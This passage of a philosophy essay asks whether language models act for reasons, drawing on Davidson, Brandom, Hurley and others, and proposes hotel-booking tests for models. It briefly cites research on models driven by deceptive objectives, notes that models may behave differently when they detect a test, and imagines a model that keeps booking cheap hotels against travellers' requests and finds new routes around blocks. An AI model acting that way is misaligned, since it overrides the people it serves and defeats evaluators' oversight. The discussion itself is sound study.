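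A follower of Davidson might compare the model to the heat-seeking missile, whose apparent wants really belonged to its designers. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) argues that an explanation makes beliefs and wants superfluous only if it competes with the explanation that mentions them and is better. The engineers' explanation of the missile meets both conditions, since we can use it to predict where the missile will turn next. "It only predicts the next word" does not obviously meet either. It doesn't compete with "it wants the program to work", just as an account of a woman's neurons doesn't compete with her wanting tea, and it doesn't help us predict which hotel a model will choose.

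Grzankowski and colleagues also warn against drawing large conclusions from odd failures. Models have had trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry", but they receive the word in chunks rather than letter by letter, so this is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. It would be harder to excuse the model that follows the list in this way, because it can read the distances and cites them in its answer.

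Davidson also thought that a speaker's words must be tied to the world through a history of reacting to the same things as other people. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that cats gave rise to the text about cats from which models learn. This connects a model's words to cats, but through the writers' encounters with them rather than the model's own. A user and a model that correct each other's mistakes in a shared document come closer to what Davidson described. By his standards, a model has the language that a dog lacks, but it is doubtful whether the model wants anything.

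### Whether a model can commit itself

Brandom would ask whether the model can answer for what it says. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) argues that it can't. Keshet is mainly concerned with moral responsibility, which on this view requires an agent to regard its actions as its own and its commitments as binding. A model may write in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and in another justify breaking one, without being able to reconcile the two or treat either as authoritative. Keshet adds that picking a word at random from the likely ones is not choosing, and that a model that writes out its reasoning first is only picking more words in the same way. Fenoglio applies Brandom's theory directly and concludes that what models write enters the game of giving and asking for reasons, because people assess it, but that the models don't keep score of anyone's commitments.

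Keshet is right that randomness isn't choice, but describes training as if it ended with pretraining. Within a conversation, a model can also do something that looks like keeping score. If it tells a traveller that a hotel is five minutes from the station, and the traveller produces a map that shows otherwise, it can withdraw the claim and the advice based on it.

*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) distinguishes Brandom's "strong" inferentialism, in which what people perceive can play a part in their inferences, from a "hyper-inferentialism" that leaves perception out. A model that has only ever received text may also fall short of Brandom's theory because it lacks perception, though it may fit the hyper version. This objection is becoming less important because many models now also take in images.

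Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, as Millière and Buckner explain, begin with the everyday observation that a model answers questions. They argue that answering makes sense only as part of a network of beliefs and intentions, so anyone who accepts that models answer questions should accept that they have beliefs and intentions too. A defence of commitments would also have to show that the model itself is answerable for what it says. When an airline's chatbot promises a refund, passengers hold the airline to it, and the model carries no damaged reputation into later conversations. A better candidate for having commitments would be a model that remembered its promises and found that people stopped relying on it when it broke them.

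Models could have reasons even if Keshet's conclusion is correct. The dog at the garden gate may have gone round to the back because the gate was shut, even though nobody holds it morally responsible for doing so. Keshet's argument counts against models having reasons only if Brandom is right that reasons require commitments.

### Mistakes of its own

Hurley required means-end flexibility and the ability to make mistakes. Models that write software have a good deal of flexibility, since they try other means when one fails. She explained animals' ability to make mistakes partly by appeal to evolution, which gives their capacities functions. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training can also give models functions. Training keeps the weights that reduce error, much as natural selection keeps traits that help an animal survive, so the network acquires a function it can fail to perform. Genes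 mutate at random, whereas training pushes the weights toward fewer errors, but Goldstein and Levinstein don't think this difference matters.

Millière and Buckner describe how researchers could trace an error to its source. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject, and its internal activity also marks the subject as plural. If changing only that activity makes the model write the right verb, then the incorrect marking caused the error. Hurley would probably call this a local fault and not yet a mistake by the whole agent.

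A bigger difficulty is that training may give a model several functions. Pretraining selects for likely text, while later training selects for answers that people rate highly or that pass a test. Suppose the people who rated a model's answers tended to prefer those that picked whichever hotel came first. A model that always picked the first hotel would be doing what its training selected for while failing the traveller. Hurley's thermostat raised the same problem. Some philosophers argue that training on people's ratings can select for factual accuracy. If so, a model can be wrong about where a hotel is, but we still don't know what would make its choice of hotel a mistake.

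Models also reverse Hurley's picture of reasons as islands, in which a monkey has reasons that concern rank but can't make the same inferences about fruit. Rothschild (2025), in *Language and Thought*, argues that AI systems trained extensively on language are the only ones that reason well across many subjects, because language omits most of the detail in a scene. All of *War and Peace* takes up about as much computer storage as half a minute of poor-quality video. A model can therefore reason about rank, fruit and hotels, but it may not be *trying* to do anything when it does. Its reasoning isn't entirely general, though. According to Millière and Buckner, Lampinen and colleagues found that models, like people, reason more accurately on problems such as Wason's card task when the content fits the logic.

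### Needs and borrowed goals

Glock's account seems to exclude models from the start, because he holds that behaviour serves a creature's needs. A model depends on electricity, but choosing hotels doesn't help it get any. By this standard the model doesn't behave, so it can't act. However, Glock explains acting for a reason in terms of goals, and goals need not serve needs, as when someone tries to complete a stamp collection.

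It is harder to say whether a model's goals are its own. Patrick Butlin, whose view Millière and Buckner summarise, counts a system as an agent if it can learn to select outputs that help it reach a goal over several steps. To have desires, it must also use its goals in practical reasoning and acquire a coherent set of them through learning. Most agents built from language models do not have desires in this sense, because designers specify their goals.

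*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) uses Davidson's distinction between a reason that merely rationalises an action and one that causes it. It defines agency as behaviour driven by the system's own objective. Its experiments can provide evidence of how a deceptive objective makes a model deceive, but they can't show that the objective is the model's own, because an objective from outside would explain the same behaviour.

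But a goal can come from outside and still belong to an agent. Trainers teach a guide dog to stop at kerbs, and evolution gave it its appetite. Whether the agent still pursues the goal when nobody is asking it to seems to matter more. The guide dog wants its dinner whatever its instructions are. We could test a model by removing an instruction, or adding a conflicting one, and seeing what it still works towards. Suppose a model kept finding cheap hotels for travellers who had asked for luxury, and found new ways to do so whenever someone blocked the old ones. It would be fair to say that saving money was its own goal.

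### Learning to talk about reasons first

Okrent and MacIntyre each argue that a creature must have goals before it can reflect on reasons. Language models seem to develop in the opposite order. They learn to write about reasons in pretraining, and developers train them to carry out tasks afterwards. A model that reflects on reasons without having had goals first is a counterexample to Okrent and MacIntyre's claim, while a model that doesn't reflect is only producing the kind of things people say when they reflect.

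Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, thinks that models already respond to reasons to some extent. Every animal that can plan can also act unprompted, because animals had to find food and avoid predators long before any could think complicated thoughts. A language model can analyse a problem at length but do nothing until someone asks. Sekatskaya concludes that the connection between initiating action and responding to reasons is an "evolutionary contingency", not a conceptual necessity.

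Sekatskaya attributes to models what John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza call weak responsiveness to reasons. An agent is weakly responsive if, in at least one alternative situation, it would recognise a sufficient reason to do something else and would do it. Sekatskaya gives the example of commenting on a friend's mediocre novel. Nobody can be both a completely honest critic and a helpful friend, and no exact rule tells us how to compromise, so a model that handles such cases well must be keeping track of other people's reasons. Sekatskaya then asks why such a model could not also respond to its own reasons.

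This argument does not refute Okrent or MacIntyre. A librarian who never approaches readers may still want to find them the right book when they ask, and a model that waits for requests might likewise have goals while it answers them. Reasoning without *initiating* anything is therefore not the same as reasoning without goals. The example of the novel also assumes what is in dispute, because a good imitation of tactful critics would produce the same comments. Weak responsiveness is also easy to satisfy, since even the ten-line hotel program has it unless we read "recognise" strictly.

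Rothschild provides better evidence that language can come first. He treats language models as proof that learning a language from large amounts of text can by itself produce significant cognitive abilities, although he leaves open how far this is true of people. If he is right, a system doesn't need a history of pursuing goals to learn to reason. But the people who wrote the text had goals, so Okrent could still say that without creatures that wanted things, there would have been no talk of reasons for a model to learn from.

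Okrent's argument about punishment also applies to training. Adjusting a network's weights only makes some outputs less frequent, and an untrained network has nothing it wants to avoid. On Okrent's view, training alone can't give a model a rule it could break. A defender of models could answer that training also produces many things it doesn't select for, so a model can fail to do what training selected it to do. This still doesn't explain how the model could recognise its failure.

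Philosophers who require more than goals and flexibility may deny that models reflect. Paul Boghossian holds that a person makes an inference only if they take the premises to support the conclusion, and Keshet says that models never do this. A model may write several explanations and settle on the most common one without endorsing it. But Millière and Buckner note that many philosophers reject conditions like Boghossian's because such conditions would exclude unconscious reasoning and much of what animals do. A philosopher who rejects such a condition because dogs fail it can't then use it to deny that models reason.

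It would also be hard to show that a model reflects on reasons but has no goals. A low price favours a hotel only if someone wants to save money. If a model kept choosing what the facts favoured as the wording and circumstances changed, we would have as much reason to credit it with an aim as with a grasp of reasons, even if it had borrowed the aim from the traveller. Models pose a greater threat to the claim that one comes before the other, since a model might acquire its aims and its grasp of reasons together. They also weaken Glock's regress reply, because a model can learn to discuss other people's reasons before it has any of its own.

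### Giving models the animals' tests

A devaluation test is easy to design for the model that follows the price. We tell it that the traveller's employer is paying the bill, so the prices stay the same but no longer matter to the traveller. If swapping the prices still changes about 79 choices in 100, the model merely has a habit of picking the smaller number. If the figure drops to about 4, its choices depended on whether a low price benefited the traveller. That result would also come close to meeting Niederl and Virányi's condition that an agent follow what a fact favours.

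A harder version would use preferences the model learned in training, such as Gregor Samsa's preferences about washing machines. If he strongly dislikes noise, we could tell the model that he has gone deaf and ask it to choose again, without feedback. It would have to combine two things it had learned separately, as the rats did after sucrose had made them ill. We could also vary the amount of training, which affects the result in rats.

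An omission test could use a booking system that cancels whichever hotel the model names and books the other one. Sheba failed the same problem when she could see the sweets. If the model is trying to get the traveller a particular hotel, it should work out from the confirmations that it has to name the other one. Telling it the rule beforehand would make the test too easy.

A well-known riddle already serves as something like an omission test for models. A father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon about to treat his injured son says, "I can't operate – that boy is my son!" The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Grzankowski and colleagues report that models kept giving this answer even when the riddle said that the mother had died in the crash, or emphasised that the surgeon was a man. Like the chicks that ran after their food, the models went on making a response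 that no longer worked. But people make similar mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's. These errors suggest a hasty association, and someone who can reason may still make them. The model's answer also has no consequences for it, so the riddle can't show whether the model's actions depend on their results.

Undermining evidence can be tested with a case like this one. Suppose a model chooses a hotel because a website lists it as five minutes from the station, then learns that the website lists every hotel that pays a fee this way. In a control condition, the model learns that the fee only buys larger photographs. Like the leaf in the chimpanzee experiment, this information leaves the evidence about distance intact. A model that just reacted badly to news of a fee would abandon the hotel in both conditions,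 whereas a model assessing its evidence should go back to comparing prices only when the fee buys the claim about distance.

Researchers have compared what models say with what they choose. In a 2025 study by Geng and colleagues, models gave their views on questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, then chose between disposable and reusable utensils. Both their stated views and their choices shifted after they debated the question or read about it. The debate or reading could have changed each separately, so this doesn't show that the stated views explain the choices. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) examines how models' reports of their own motivation relate to which of two tasks they choose, how much effort they put in and how well they perform.

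Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a study of the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or refuses. ChatGPT based on GPT-3 tended to offer more if it had previously played the responder. They take this as a sign that models can use game theory with other agents. But it could also be an example of the instability that worries them, since earlier text changed what the model did. To find out, we would need to know whether offering more helped the model achieve something.

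### Tests that models have read about

Unlike a rat in a devaluation experiment, a language model could pass a test of acting for reasons by reproducing an answer from its training data. That data may well include accounts of the chimpanzees and the stone, along with explanations of what a rational subject should do. Changing the names or objects in the test may not be enough to prevent this. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that nobody has settled how new a test must be, and that developers rarely disclose what their models were trained on. They also note that people do better on tests that resemble ones they have seen before.

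Random preferences like Gregor's avoid part of this problem, because they don't appear in a model's training text. Researchers can also control what a small model is trained on. Othello has four possible opening moves, and Li and colleagues trained a version of their model without any games that began with one particular opening. It did equally well in those games. We could similarly train a model on text that never mentions unreliable sources, although removing every such mention from human writing would leave little text.

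Models may also behave differently if they detect that they are being tested. It would therefore be better to hide the test in ordinary work, such as booking a trip, and mention the crucial fact in passing. Researchers should record which hotel the model books before asking it why.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that research on what goes on inside models should start from their behaviour in varied circumstances. They cite the neuroscientist Krakauer and colleagues, who argued that nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather on its own. Researchers often look for beliefs by training a second network, called a probe, to detect whether a model represents a statement as true. But a person can *accept* a statement for practical purposes without believing it, as a lawyer may assume that a client is innocent.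 Raising the stakes can change what people accept but should not change what they believe. Friedman and Duede doubt that current probes can distinguish the two, but we could raise the stakes and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

Friedman and Duede recommend *severe tests*, which a system would almost certainly fail if it lacked the ability in question. Swapping the distances is not a severe test of whether a system acts for reasons, because the ten-line hotel program passes it. But the program would still pick the hotel nearer the station if the traveller said they were coming by car and wanted the cheaper one. Friedman and Duede would also vary the model's training, standing instructions and tools, the wording of the request, and how much of the earlier conversation the model can see.

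Goldstein and Levinstein expect to learn more from looking inside models, because researchers can examine every part of a network but have much less behavioural evidence about models than about people. For questions about reasons, behaviour seems the better place to start. If Hurley is right, reasons belong to the whole agent, and the hotel tests show what the whole system's choice depends on. Internal evidence becomes important when two explanations predict the same choices. Psychologists used brain lesions to separate two processes in rats, and researchers can intervene much more precisely in a network.

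Friedman and Duede accept that what we learn about a model in one setting may not hold in another. A model might choose hotels by what suits the traveller but flights by their position in the list. Like Hurley's monkey, it would then have reasons in one context that it couldn't apply in another.
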